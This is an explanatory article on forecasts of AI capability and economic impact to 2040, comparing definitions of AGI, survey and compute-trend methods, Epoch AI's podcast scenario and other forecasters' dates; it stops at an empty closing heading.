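# Forecasts of AI to 2040: when cognitive work could be automated, how fast AI would spread, and why forecasters disagree

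## What exactly is being forecast?

AI forecasters try to estimate when computer systems will reach given levels of ability and what will follow. Much of their work concerns cognitive tasks, which need no physical action, such as drafting a contract, answering a customer's question or debugging a program. Cognitive automation means AI doing such tasks. It is "full" or "broad" when AI can do all or nearly all of them as well as a person and at no greater cost. Forecasters use surveys of researchers, prediction markets, trends in computing power and tests of AI systems, and their dates range from the late 2020s to well past mid-century.

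Some of that spread is real disagreement, and some of it comes from people using one name for different things. The usual name is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most or all cognitive work. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, lists eight definitions in use. It also finds that people with similar training and the same data still disagree when they use the same definition. Language models largely drafted the review, and people then checked it.

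### Ability, use and economic effect

Forecasts often don't distinguish between a system being able to do a piece of work, firms using it for that work, and the economy changing as a result. Years can pass between these events.

Suppose an AI company finds in 2027 that its new system can handle a bank's calls about lost cards, disputed payments and changes of address as well as the bank's staff do, for less money. (All dates in this example are invented.) The capability now exists, but the bank still employs the same number of people. Someone has to connect the system to the account records, satisfy the regulator about identity checks and settle who pays when the system refunds the wrong customer. The bank's contract with an outside call-handling firm also runs until 2029. The bank starts by using the AI for balance enquiries, watches the complaints for a year, and by 2031 sends it most calls.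 One bank's savings are too small to have much effect on national statistics. Those change noticeably in about 2035, once most large employers have done the same and lower costs have led to lower prices.

Forecasters who gave 2027, 2031 and 2035 as the year "AI automates call centres" could all claim to be right. Sarma and colleagues make the same point about a researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045.

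It is unclear how long the gaps will last. When American factories electrified, productivity gains across the sector came two to four decades after the first adoption, according to Sarma and colleagues. AI could spread faster, since ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months and firms can adopt software without new wiring. The events can also happen out of order. For example, a firm can start using AI that does half of a job before AI can do all of it. In a 2025 podcast by the research institute Epoch AI, staff members Jaime Sevilla and Yafah Edelman discussed the possibility that spending on chips and data centres would show up in economic output by 2030 more clearly than the use of AI.

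Diffusion is the spread of a technology through firms and households, and it has depth as well as breadth. If every agent in the call centre keeps a chatbot open but the bank doesn't reroute any calls, diffusion is broad but shallow.

### The main targets

Sevilla and Edelman asked when AI will be able to do all cognitive tasks as cheaply as a human. Their definition doesn't require robots, or that anyone choose to buy the AI. Epoch AI estimates that tasks people could do entirely remotely take up about 30% of working time in the United States, so an AI that met the definition could still leave most work unautomated.

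The best-known survey, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025), has a wider target. It asked 2,778 AI researchers in 2023 about "high-level machine intelligence", defined as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Those tasks include surgery and wiring a house. The survey asked respondents to think of "feasibility, not adoption". In a separate list of 39 tasks, including telephone banking, a task counted as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could implement it within a year if it chose to, so a task can be feasible before anyone has built the system.

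Grace and colleagues asked other respondents a second question, about "full automation of labor", which is reached when machines could be built to carry out any occupation better and more cheaply than people. The questionnaire repeats the instruction about feasibility, so this target does not require economic deployment, although Sarma and colleagues describe it as doing so. The pooled answers gave an even chance that machines could do every task by 2047 and every occupation by 2116. The two dates should be similar, because a machine that can do every task can presumably do every job.

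Grace and colleagues say they do not know why the answers differ. The question about occupations came after a series about particular jobs, including one that the respondent expected to be among the last to be automated. Only the question about tasks included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Quoting just one of the dates as what AI researchers expect means choosing one wording over the other. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends combining the two sets of answers.

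The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) defines AGI more tightly. LEAP repeatedly surveys AI scientists, economists and other experts, along with superforecasters (people with a verified record of accurate forecasting). Under the definition in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the system must outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the occupation's useful non-physical tasks. It must be on sale but need not have any buyers, and it may cost up to five times as much as the equivalent human labour. This definition requires better performance than Epoch AI's but allows a higher price. An AI that outperformed 90% of lawyers at four times the cost could meet it, even though an employer would have little financial reason to replace a lawyer who costs a typical amount.

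The "automated coder" is much narrower. The forecasting group AI Futures (2025) introduced it as an AI able to replace the entire coding staff of a company trying to build AGI. AI Futures' *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) describes it through a hypothetical choice in which the company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.

The automated coder is a weaker condition than it sounds, because people may still be better at many parts of the job. It corresponds roughly to "parity", one of three degrees of automation that the blog Planned Obsolescence distinguishes. At "adequacy", machines alone can make at least some progress in a sector. At "parity", losing the machines would hurt output more than losing the people. At "supremacy", output would rise if the people left.

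It also differs from the share of code that AI writes. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites a report by the AI company Anthropic that its model Claude wrote more than 90% of the code merged into the company's codebase. That figure measures who wrote the code, not how the company would fare without the engineers who decide what to build and check the result.

| Target | Scope | Physical work? | Adoption? |
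|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's full cognitive automation | All cognitive tasks, as cheaply as a human | No | No |
| High-level machine intelligence | Every task, better and more cheaply | Yes | No |
| Full automation of labor | Every occupation, better and more cheaply | Yes | No |
| LEAP's AGI | Nearly all tasks in non-physical jobs, at up to five times human cost | No | Must be on sale |
| Automated coder | Coding at an AI company | No | No |

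None of the five requires firms to use the system, so a date for any of them refers to the first event in the call-centre story.

Comparisons across forecasters tend to blur these distinctions. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) charts fifteen forecasters and groups under one working definition: AI can do most purely cognitive labour better, faster and more cheaply than people. It describes the fit as "a bit of a stretch" for some of them. The mismatch matters most for forecasters who expect powerful AI within a few years because, according to Planned Obsolescence, a change of definition can easily double or triple their median timeline.

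### What a single year leaves out

Even with the target fixed, "2034" can mean several things. Suppose that a forecaster in 2026 spreads 100 chances over the possible arrival dates of full cognitive automation:

| Arrival | Chances | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 2027–2031 | 10 | 10 |
| 2032–2036 | 18 | 28 |
| 2037–2041 | 15 | 43 |
| 2042–2046 | 12 | 55 |
| 2047–2051 | 9 | 64 |
| 2052–2056 | 7 | 71 |
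| 2057–2100 | 24 | 95 |
| After 2100, or never | 5 | 100 |

The mode is the most likely outcome. Here it is 2034, the middle of the five-year band with the most chances. The 24 chances in the 2057–2100 row are spread over 44 years, so no single year there is very likely. The median is the date the forecaster thinks is as likely to be too early as too late. The running total reaches 43 at the end of 2041 and passes 50 in late 2044, so the median is about 2044. A 90% interval leaves out five chances at each end and runs from 2029 to 2100.

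This forecaster can correctly call 2034 the most likely year while giving only about a 21% chance of arrival by the end of it. A listener who takes 2034 as the year when the chance reaches 50% is a decade too early. Real forecasts can cause this confusion. One of the two Epoch AI speakers explicitly gave 2034 as a mode. The other gave 2035, with a 90% interval from 2027 to 2045 or 2050, but didn't specify whether 2035 was a mode or a median.

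Forecasts of this kind have a long tail of late dates because the event cannot happen before today, but there is no limit on how late it can happen. AI Futures also expects computing power and the research workforce to grow more slowly in later years, so any progress still needed then would take longer. Eli Lifland of AI Futures gave a forecast with this skew for the automated coder in December 2025. His median was mid-2032, with a 10% chance of arrival by mid-2027 and a 90% chance by 2085.

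A conditional forecast assumes that some other event happens. LEAP's median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median year is 2050, with a 75% chance by 2065. News reports can easily shorten this to "experts expect AGI by 2050", which drops the condition. Without the condition, the chance is roughly 40% by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5) and 60% by 2065 (0.8 × 0.75), so it reaches 50% between those years. These figures are approximate because medians taken across many people do not multiply exactly.

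Forecasts also depend on conditions that are easier to overlook. AI Futures decided in 2026 that its dates assume progress "as fast as is technically feasible", so a date missed because of a government-imposed slowdown would not count as an error. *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), from METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, assumes that computing power and methods keep improving at current rates. Adding a condition can also change a forecast considerably. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a pilot study in which superforecasters gave an 8% chance that AI would soon make six years' worth of progress in two years. Forecasters' estimates rose to 18% on the assumption that AI already outperforms human researchers on month-long projects.

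### Training compute, algorithmic progress and time horizon

Training compute is the number of calculations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. It depends on how many chips run, how fast and for how long. For example, 100,000 chips that each complete 400 trillion useful operations a second for 100 days perform about 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Sevilla and Edelman discussed a run of 10²⁹ FLOP by 2030, about a thousand times the compute of the largest runs when they spoke. A thousandfold increase takes a little over four years if compute grows fivefold a year, and more than six years if it grows threefold.

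Algorithmic progress is improvement in methods that gives the same capability for less compute. Halving the compute needed for a given skill has the same effect as doubling a laboratory's computing power. Forecasters therefore often multiply compute by algorithmic efficiency to get "effective compute", so five times the compute and twice the efficiency make a tenfold gain. This figure is less reliable than it looks, because measuring efficiency requires a way to tell that two models are equally capable. AI Futures also now calls the idea that a single compute number determines capability "increasingly fraught".

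A time horizon measures a model's ability by the length of the tasks it can complete. METR times skilled people on a set of software tasks, gives the same tasks to a model, fits a curve of success against task length, and finds the length at which the model succeeds half the time, or 80% of the time. In May 2026 it put the 80% horizon of a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3 hours and 6 minutes. The hours are human working time; the model may finish much sooner. No one knows what horizon would amount to an automated coder. Daniel Kokotajlo of AI Futures asked in 2025 whether an 80% horizon of a month would be enough, or whether it would have to be a hundred years. Results also depend on the tasks and the pass mark. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), experienced workers judged AI output on more than 6,000 text-based tasks drawn from American occupations.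 On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, success rose from roughly 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to above 70% by the third quarter of 2025. Those figures cover many kinds of office work and do not convert into a horizon on METR's software tasks.

### Growth rates as doubling times

Forecasts of the economic effect usually give annual growth rates, which are hard to picture. An economy growing at an annual rate *g* doubles in ln 2 / ln(1 + *g*) years.

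| Annual growth | Doubling time | Size after ten years (start = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 35 years | 1.2 |
| 4% | 18 years | 1.5 |
| 10% | 7 years | 2.6 |
| 30% | 2.6 years | 13.8 |

The 2% row is roughly how fast rich economies have grown over the past 70 years. At 4%, output doubles about once in a generation. At 10%, it doubles twice in just under fifteen years. Economists and AI researchers call growth of about 30% a year or more "explosive", and Sevilla and Edelman add that it should average that rate for at least five years in a row. Five years of 30% growth would make the economy 3.7 times its starting size.

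## What happens by 2040 if present trends continue?

Sevilla, who directs Epoch AI, and Edelman, then its head of data and trends, think the economy could enter explosive growth sometime between 2035 and 2045. They explained how in "Forecasting AI progress until 2040", an episode of Epoch AI's podcast *Epoch After Hours* released on 4 September 2025. They extended trends that the institute had tracked for years and chose what seemed most likely to happen at each step. They expected large political reactions but left them out to give a baseline. Sevilla doubted that all their colleagues would agree with the result, so it isn't an official Epoch AI forecast.

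Epoch AI's transcript has almost no speaker labels, so readers have to infer who is talking from the order of the turns and from places where one speaker names the other. These clues are enough to attribute the main dates and the investment rule, but some smaller remarks could belong to either speaker.

| Period | What happens to AI | Economic growth |
|---|---|---|
| 2025–2030 | Training compute keeps growing fast, to about 10²⁹ FLOP | About 4% a year |
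| 2030–2035 | Compute grows more slowly; full cognitive automation arrives in 2034 or 2035 | About 10% a year |
| 2035 to 2040 or 2045 | Companies build robots in huge numbers, and AI takes over physical work too | Explosive |

### Training compute to 2030

When Edelman spoke, the compute used to train the largest models was growing about fivefold a year, but Edelman thought that growth was already slowing. Part of it had come from longer training runs, which companies have good reasons not to extend much further. A company that waits can train with better chips and methods, and a run of many months delays turning the model into a product. Epoch AI estimates that training time has grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020, and that runs longer than about nine months don't make economic sense. At that rate, the largest models would reach the limit in about 2027.

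Edelman estimated that without longer runs, training compute would grow 2.5 to 3 times a year. Dividing the fivefold growth by the factor of 1.4 from longer runs leaves about 3.6, so her estimate implies that something else also slows, such as growth in the share of its chips that a company gives to its largest run. She accepted that companies could keep up the fivefold pace for a couple of years by training on whole clusters instead of parts of them, but she didn't expect them to.

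Even so, she thought that someone would complete a run of 10²⁹ FLOP by 2030. The thousandfold increase that the speakers attached to this figure doesn't fit the growth rates they had just discussed. Suppose that the largest run of 2025 used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Five years of growth would then give:

| Growth per year | Increase over five years | Largest run in 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 times | 3,125 times | 1.6 × 10³⁰ FLOP |
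| 3 times | 243 times | 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP |
| 2.5 times | 98 times | 4.9 × 10²⁸ FLOP |

A run of 10²⁹ FLOP would be about 200 times the 2025 maximum, not 1,000 times, so it fits Edelman's slower growth of about threefold a year.

The same mismatch appears in Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a report commissioned by Google DeepMind. Like the podcast, it gives 10²⁹ FLOP by 2030 and a thousandfold increase, but it expects a different growth rate, with compute continuing to grow four- to fivefold a year until then. Fourfold annual growth for five years is almost exactly a thousandfold increase, so the report's figures are consistent if the starting point is about 10²⁶ FLOP. If the starting point is 5 × 10²⁶, the same growth would lead to a training run at least five times larger than 10²⁹ FLOP.

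More recent growth in chip sales is closer to Edelman's pace. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. But training runs can grow faster than the total stock of chips for a while, because a single large run occupied only about 2.5% of installed capacity, by Epoch AI's estimate.

### What AI would do in 2030

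Sevilla and Edelman expected that by 2030 AI agents would do simple computer tasks cheaply and reliably. AI would write most or all code, answer calls in call centres and produce first drafts of contracts. It would also have done most of the work of solving one famous problem in mathematics or physics, with a mathematician guiding it. They disagreed about how much checking people would still do.

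Sevilla based his 4% growth figure on AI companies' revenue, which was tens of billions of dollars a year and had been roughly tripling annually. He thought tripling would be very hard to keep up but that doubling every year until 2030 was believable. Five doublings would turn $20 billion into $640 billion. He judged that several hundred billion dollars a year would be enough to raise American economic growth from about 2% to 4%, but he didn't show how that revenue would produce the extra growth.

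Revenue has so far grown faster than he assumed. OpenAI's annualised revenue rose from $13 billion in August 2025 to more than $40 billion a year later, according to *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026).

*AI in 2030* makes similar projections for spending and revenue. The cluster for the largest training run would cost about $200 billion, and revenue would pass hundreds of billions of dollars before 2030 if it kept tripling. In that report, Epoch AI is more cautious about what AI would do for its users. It expects scientists to have at least an assistant comparable to the coding tools of 2025, which would probably raise productivity in desk work by 10–20%. It says the effect could be larger, because that range comes from trials of older systems.

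### How much will investors spend?

Edelman's forecast depends on investors basing their spending on what AI earns now and assuming that those earnings will keep growing for another year or two. She thinks they do this because they don't know whether to invest billions of dollars in AI or tens of trillions, and guessing too high by a factor of a hundred would ruin them. She sees the same uncertainty in the British railway boom and the dot-com boom.

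Sevilla named the rule "Yafah Math" and summarized it for Edelman. Under this rule, investment in a year is about ten times that year's AI revenue. Each further tenfold expansion of infrastructure takes a year longer than the last, so a tenfold expansion takes one year, a hundredfold three, a thousandfold six and a ten-thousandfold ten. Edelman agreed with the summary but called the numbers very approximate.

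The argument about lengthening build times is better supported. Edelman and her colleague Anson Ho make it in Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, published the day after the podcast. A company can rent a few thousand chips almost immediately. Buying tens of thousands takes about half a year, building a data centre takes one to two years, and building a new factory for advanced chips takes four to five. Longer construction also makes investors wait longer to see what the last expansion earned.

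Edelman and Ho use OpenAI as an example. In 2025 it probably had more than $15 billion worth of computing power, growing by a factor of about 2.2 a year. If that growth continued, OpenAI would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030. Adjusting for lead times moves the date to about 2035. The size of this adjustment is uncertain. At the start of their Epoch AI article, Edelman and Ho estimate about a year of extra lead time for each tenfold increase, but near the end they treat the estimate as eight months and say that four is plausible.

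The multiple of ten is much less well supported. Edelman presented it as a description of how investors have behaved and didn't derive it from data. She also allowed that impressive results can sometimes attract investment before revenue does. If revenue reached $640 billion in 2030, the rule would imply $6.4 trillion of investment in one year, which is about 6% of world output. Increasing spending another tenfold from there would be hard, whatever investors believed.

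### GATE and its planner

Edelman offered her rule as an alternative to Epoch AI's own economic model, GATE (Growth and AI Transition Endogenous). She disagreed with the model most about investment.

The model in *GATE* (2025) turns spending on chips and research into effective compute, and then turns effective compute into automation. The share of tasks that AI can do rises in proportion to the logarithm of the largest training run's effective compute, reaching 100% at a chosen level of compute. Compute not needed for training is used to run "digital workers", which perform the tasks that AI can do.

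The last calculation is of economic output. GATE combines the quantities *Tᵢ* of all the different tasks into one total for labour, *T*:

*T* = (∫₀¹ *Tᵢ*^ρ d*i*)^(1/ρ), with ρ below zero

*Tᵢ* includes both people and digital workers for a task that AI can do, but only people for the rest. The total combines with capital and fixed resources such as land to produce output. Some of that output pays for more chips and research, and the cycle repeats.

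A negative ρ means that tasks depend on one another, so doing much more of one doesn't make up for a shortage of another. At the default value of −0.65, if AI could do an unlimited amount of half the tasks while people did the same amount of the other half as before, total labour would rise only 2.9-fold. It would rise further if the people whose tasks AI had taken over moved to the remaining half. GATE can be run with or without that movement.

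*AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) found that an imaginary "social planner" would invest $25 trillion in AI in 2025. To maximize the total value of consumption over time, the planner chooses how much the world consumes and how much it invests. By default, the planner knows in advance how much compute it takes to automate every task. Workers worldwide earn about $50 trillion a year, so it is worth spending enormous sums to bring full automation sooner.

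Nobody invested anything close to that. Potlogea and Ho tried combining two of the model's optional settings that make the planner more cautious. In one, the planner believed there was a 50% chance that automation would stop at 30% of tasks. In the other, the planner undervalued the returns to research, as private companies do when competitors benefit from their discoveries. With both settings, initial AI investment fell from 24% of world output to about 15%, still far above the real figure. They couldn't identify the main reason for the gap, but thought it might partly mean that the world was investing too little.

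Edelman objected that real investors don't behave like the planner. She described GATE as assuming that investors weigh probabilities, which fits the optional setting better than the default, which has no uncertainty. Her main point holds in both settings, because GATE calculates how much it would be worth investing if its assumptions were true, while she wanted to predict how much people will invest. Epoch AI similarly says in the model's documentation that the results are conditional on the chosen assumptions and aren't its own forecasts.

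### How the speakers reached 2034 and 2035

Sevilla called his method for estimating when all cognitive work could be automated "very crude" and said he hadn't given it much thought. He started by comparing two OpenAI models, GPT-2 from 2019 and GPT-4 from 2023. GPT-4 took roughly 10,000 times as much compute to train and was far more capable. Sevilla expected the models of 2030 to improve on those of 2025 by a similar amount. He thought they would be able to write all code and solve open problems in mathematics, but would still be unable to do some cognitive tasks, such as keeping track of a strategic situation.

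He then guessed that the remaining tasks would need less than another 10,000-fold increase in compute, "maybe half of that". He seems to have meant half as many powers of ten, two instead of four, because his next figure was 100. He expected construction to slow after 2030, so he thought companies might reach that hundredfold increase by 2034.

The comparison with GPT-2 and GPT-4 overstates how much training compute will grow between now and 2030. An increase of 200 times, or even 1,000 times, is much smaller than one of 10,000 times. The comparison comes from Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030*, which measured growth from GPT-4. It found that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be feasible by 2030 and would exceed GPT-4 by as much as GPT-4 exceeded GPT-2. The Decoder's *AI scaling could increase by a factor of 10,000 by 2030* puts that gap at 10,000 times, which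 implies that GPT-4 used about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A 2025 run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP was already 25 times larger than that, so about a third of the increase, measured in powers of ten, had happened before Sevilla and Edelman spoke.

Sevilla's last step also includes very little slowdown. A hundredfold increase in four years means growth of about 3.2 times a year, slightly faster than the growth that leads to 10²⁹ FLOP in 2030. If growth fell to twofold a year after 2030, the hundredfold increase would take until about 2037, and at 1.5 times a year it would take until about 2041. Edelman's build times, counted from 2025, would let infrastructure grow only about twelvefold between 2030 and 2034.

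Companies could close some of that gap by using more of their chips for training. Better methods could close more of it, but Sevilla and Edelman thought that better methods come mainly from large experiments, so a shortage of compute would slow their development too. 2034 looks a few years early on their own assumptions about compute, unless the remaining tasks need less compute than Sevilla guessed.

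Edelman gave no calculation for 2035, the year she usually names when people ask. She said she had put about as much effort into it as Sevilla had into his date. The two dates are only a year apart, but this isn't very reassuring, since both speakers work from the same organisation's data and neither date is based on much calculation.

Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* argues that trends in compute can't predict when AI will match skilled people at every cognitive task, so it gives no date. Existing tests may leave out the tasks hardest for AI, and on some tests there has been little progress to extrapolate. Nobody knows how much more compute the remaining abilities would take, or whether they also depend on methods no one has found. Sevilla had to guess the amount of extra compute in order to get from 2030 to 2034.

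### Robots, and the end of the forecast

Sevilla expected full cognitive automation to bring growth of about 10% a year. He thought ten years at that rate would bring as much technological change as the thirty years from 1995 to 2025. The speakers also expected high unemployment and a loss of value for many skills, probably starting by 2030 and almost certainly by 2035. They thought AI would become a dominant issue in elections. Edelman suggested that the American government might respond quickly, as it did when unemployment jumped during the Covid pandemic and it spent trillions of dollars.

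Sevilla thought that growth much above 10% would need robots, because so much work is physical. Edelman was less sure, since a huge increase in cognitive labour might speed up research enough to reach that growth without them. In their main scenario, they assumed that companies start building robots in earnest around 2035, when AI is good enough to control them, and that production grows for three years. By 2038, the scenario has a workforce of hundreds of millions of robots, possibly billions.

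Edelman said that by 2040 her forecasting fails and the world "goes bananas", though neither she nor Sevilla calculated anything for that year. Sevilla agreed that their models break down at that stage, and in his summary he put the change anywhere from 2035 to 2045. Edelman suggested that it would then take five years or less to capture the Sun's entire energy output, while Sevilla thought this might still be centuries away even with growth far above today's.

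### How uncertain are the dates?

Edelman gave a wide 90% interval, from 2027 to 2045 or 2050, because she took much faster and much slower outcomes seriously and didn't want anyone to treat 2035 as definitive. She felt strongly both that the projection as a whole was too fast and that it was too slow.

Sevilla gave no interval, but he said that the story described his mode and that his median was "potentially a decade later". A decade after 2034 would put his median at about 2044. He explained that he could think of more ways for progress to slow down than to speed up. Edelman replied that her own mode and median were probably closer together.

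The two forecasts therefore differ more than the dates 2034 and 2035 suggest. If Edelman considers dates before and after her interval equally likely, she gives about a 5% chance that full cognitive automation comes after 2045 or 2050. Sevilla's remark implies about a 50% chance that it comes after 2044.

Sevilla also said that their exact story was very unlikely to happen. A sequence of events can be unlikely even if each step is the most likely outcome. If a forecast has five steps and each has a 60% chance of going as described, the chance that all five do is about 8%.

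Another Epoch AI forecast from 2025, Erdil's *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, gave a median of about 20 years until the full automation of remote work, which means about 2045. That is almost the same as Sevilla's median, though a decade later than the date he named.

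## When do forecasters expect broad cognitive automation?

Sevilla and Edelman's dates of 2034 and 2035 are near the middle of the published forecasts. Leaders of AI companies mostly predict earlier dates, and large surveys of researchers give later ones. The dates differ partly because the forecasts are for different levels of automation, from writing software to doing every job.

The table includes some forecasters not introduced earlier. Metaculus is a website that pools its users' predictions. Brendan Halstead works with Kokotajlo and Lifland at AI Futures. Cybernews, an online publication, polled 103 AI researchers in October 2026, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026). Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argue that AI is a "normal technology" whose effects will take decades to arrive.

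| Who | Stated | Target | Median | Range or other odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | January 2025 | AI better than almost all humans at almost everything | – | 2026 or 2027 |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | January 2025 | AGI, undefined | – | Before 2029 |
| Kokotajlo, AI Futures | Mid-2026 | Automated coder | About spring 2028 | – |
| Halstead, AI Futures | Mid-2026 | Automated coder | Before 2030 | 60% by January 2030, 80% by January 2035 |
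| Cybernews poll | October 2026 | AI matching a well-trained person on a wide range of intellectual tasks | 2029–2031 | 22% think it exists, 4% think it impossible |
| Lifland, AI Futures | December 2025 | Automated coder | Mid-2032 | 10% by mid-2027, 90% by 2085 |
| Metaculus | July 2026 | General AI, including robotics | October 2032 | 25% by 2029 (in February 2026) |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | August 2025 | AI with all human cognitive abilities | – | 2030–2035 |
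| Edelman, Epoch AI | September 2025 | All cognitive tasks at human cost | 2035, possibly a mode | 90%: 2027 to 2045 or 2050 |
| AI Impacts survey | December 2024 | Every task, including physical ones | 2042 | – |
| Sevilla, Epoch AI | September 2025 | All cognitive tasks at human cost | About 2044 (mode 2034) | – |
| Erdil | 2025 | All remote work | About 2045 | – |
| LEAP superforecasters | Spring 2026 | LEAP's AGI | 2047, if before 2100 | – |
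| LEAP experts | Spring 2026 | LEAP's AGI | 2050, if before 2100 | 25% by 2039, 75% by 2065 |
| AI Impacts survey | December 2024 | Every occupation | 2098 | – |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | 2025 | Large economic and social effects | – | Decades |

### The early dates

Company leaders usually name a year or two without giving odds, so their forecasts have no median to compare. They also define AGI loosely. They have money to raise and a reason to promote their own work, but they also see the next generation of models before anyone else does. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the careers-advice charity 80,000 Hours, counts them among the most accurate about recent progress, though too optimistic, and says they may be wrong by only a few years. Amodei has already moved his date later since early 2025, according to FutureSearch.

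In 2026, AI Futures researchers began using "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies, to estimate when the automated coder will arrive. Kokotajlo's central estimates were that uplift was 2 in mid-2026, that the amount above 1 doubles every five months, and that an automated coder corresponds to an uplift of 20. On these estimates, the amount above 1 has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂ 19 ≈ 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months. That puts the automated coder's arrival in spring 2028.

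Current uplift is uncertain. Anthropic's employees put it at about 4 in an April 2026 survey. METR measured between 1.04 and 1.2, but thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. But starting from 1.2 instead of 2 delays Kokotajlo's date by only about a year, while the delay is almost two years if uplift doubles every ten months instead of five. The five-month doubling time is based partly on employees' impressions, and it is hard to know whether it will last.

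An automated coder would still leave most cognitive work to people. AI Futures has a separate milestone for AI that equals or beats the best human experts in almost every kind of cognitive work. Halstead thinks a gap of more than five years between the two milestones is "quite unlikely" once AI also speeds up the design and production of chips. If "quite unlikely" means a 15% chance, his 60% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 implies at least a 51% chance of expert-level AI by January 2035.

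Metaculus users gave a 50% chance of AGI by 2033 in February 2026, according to 80,000 Hours, and Metaculus's list of questions showed October 2032 in late July. The date is close to Edelman's, but the target is different. Metaculus requires general robotic abilities, so slow progress in robotics could delay the date until after AI can do every desk job. But it doesn't require the ability to carry out long projects or have new scientific ideas, so an AI could qualify before it can do most remote jobs. 80,000 Hours also suspects that the people who answer are unusually interested in AI.

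The Cybernews poll was small and defined AGI extremely loosely, as able to do "a wide range" of intellectual tasks, which people can reasonably think today's systems already manage. About 22% of respondents thought that AGI already existed, another 24% expected it within two years and 19% in three to five, so the median answer is somewhere between 2029 and 2031. But 52% also thought that AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough.

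### Fifteen people with a similar definition

FutureSearch reduces this confusion by tracking only forecasters whose definitions it considers close enough to compare and who have published at least two precise forecasts with confidence intervals. It charts their medians on a scale from 2026 to 2046.

The forecasts on the chart range from Kokotajlo's, at the early end, to those of Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil, both formerly of Epoch AI, at the late end. The chart also includes the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt and the Metaculus community. Everyone who revised a forecast between January and April 2026 moved it earlier, including Lifland, so his mid-2032 forecast in the table is somewhat outdated.

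Forecasts that use similar definitions of AGI therefore still differ by well over a decade. Kokotajlo and Erdil disagree about what will happen, not just about what AGI means.

The chart is less useful as a measure of what experts in general think. FutureSearch chose these forecasters partly because it believes they have the best track records, but people who repeatedly publish dated AGI forecasts probably take the prospect more seriously than most AI researchers do. A forecast of the mid-2030s would be late compared with some of theirs, but early in a survey of the whole field.

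### Every task by 2042, every occupation by 2098

AI Impacts surveyed the field again in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, gives the new dates as 2042 for every task and 2098 for every occupation. The dates in the 2023 survey were 2047 and 2116.

AI Impacts emailed 19,874 addresses, received 2,052 replies and analysed 1,580 of them after removing people it had invited by mistake. It thinks the sample probably contains too few researchers from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at the conferences and in the journal it draws names from. The answers were published 21 months after they were collected. AI Impacts' *FAQ* describes the survey rounds as very similar, apart from a few added questions and an expansion from two publication venues to six in 2023.

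AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) had 1,714 respondents to the question about tasks and 774 to the one about occupations. AI Impacts assigned the questions at random, so the two groups should have held similar views. The 69-year gap between their forecast dates must therefore come mainly from differences between the questions.

The same conflict appears with a single job. Respondents to the 2023 survey gave roughly a 25% chance that machines could do every task by the early 2030s, but the median respondent gave a 5% chance that AI could do an AI researcher's job by 2033, according to 80,000 Hours. A machine that can do every task can do AI research, so the second chance should be at least as high as the first. The answers were combined differently for each figure, but this is unlikely to explain a fivefold difference.

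80,000 Hours suggests that respondents may have imagined people keeping a few jobs, such as the priesthood, even after machines could do everything better. If so, they ignored the instruction in both questions to leave aside work in which being human is an advantage in itself. Another suggestion is that they didn't think very carefully. In support of this, Grace and colleagues found that only 7.6% of respondents said they had thought extensively about when AI would become smarter than people.

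The format of a question also affects forecasts, even when its definition stays the same. Grace and colleagues asked half the respondents what year the chance of machines doing every task would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. They asked the other half for the chance of it happening within 10, 20 and 40 years. The first group gave a 50% chance by about 2040, and the second by about 2057. The published estimate of 2047 combines both groups' answers.

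The 2047 date is the year when an averaged probability curve reaches 50%, not the middle researcher's answer. AI Impacts fits a curve to each person's answers and then averages the curves. People who answer "never" stay in the calculation with a date 100 million years away. If three respondents in ten thought an event would never happen, the other seven would have to give it a 71% chance on average before the averaged curve reached 50%. This method can therefore give a much later date than the date by which most respondents think the event is likely.

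Grace and colleagues also made a less direct estimate by asking researchers how much of the distance to human-level ability their own area had covered since they began working in it. An area that had covered a third of the distance in ten years would need another twenty at the same pace. The median projection was 19 years, or 2042, which is close to the answer about tasks and about 70 years earlier than the answer about occupations. This makes the occupation dates look like outliers, although human-level ability is easier to reach in one area than in all of them.

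### What LEAP's experts expect by 2040

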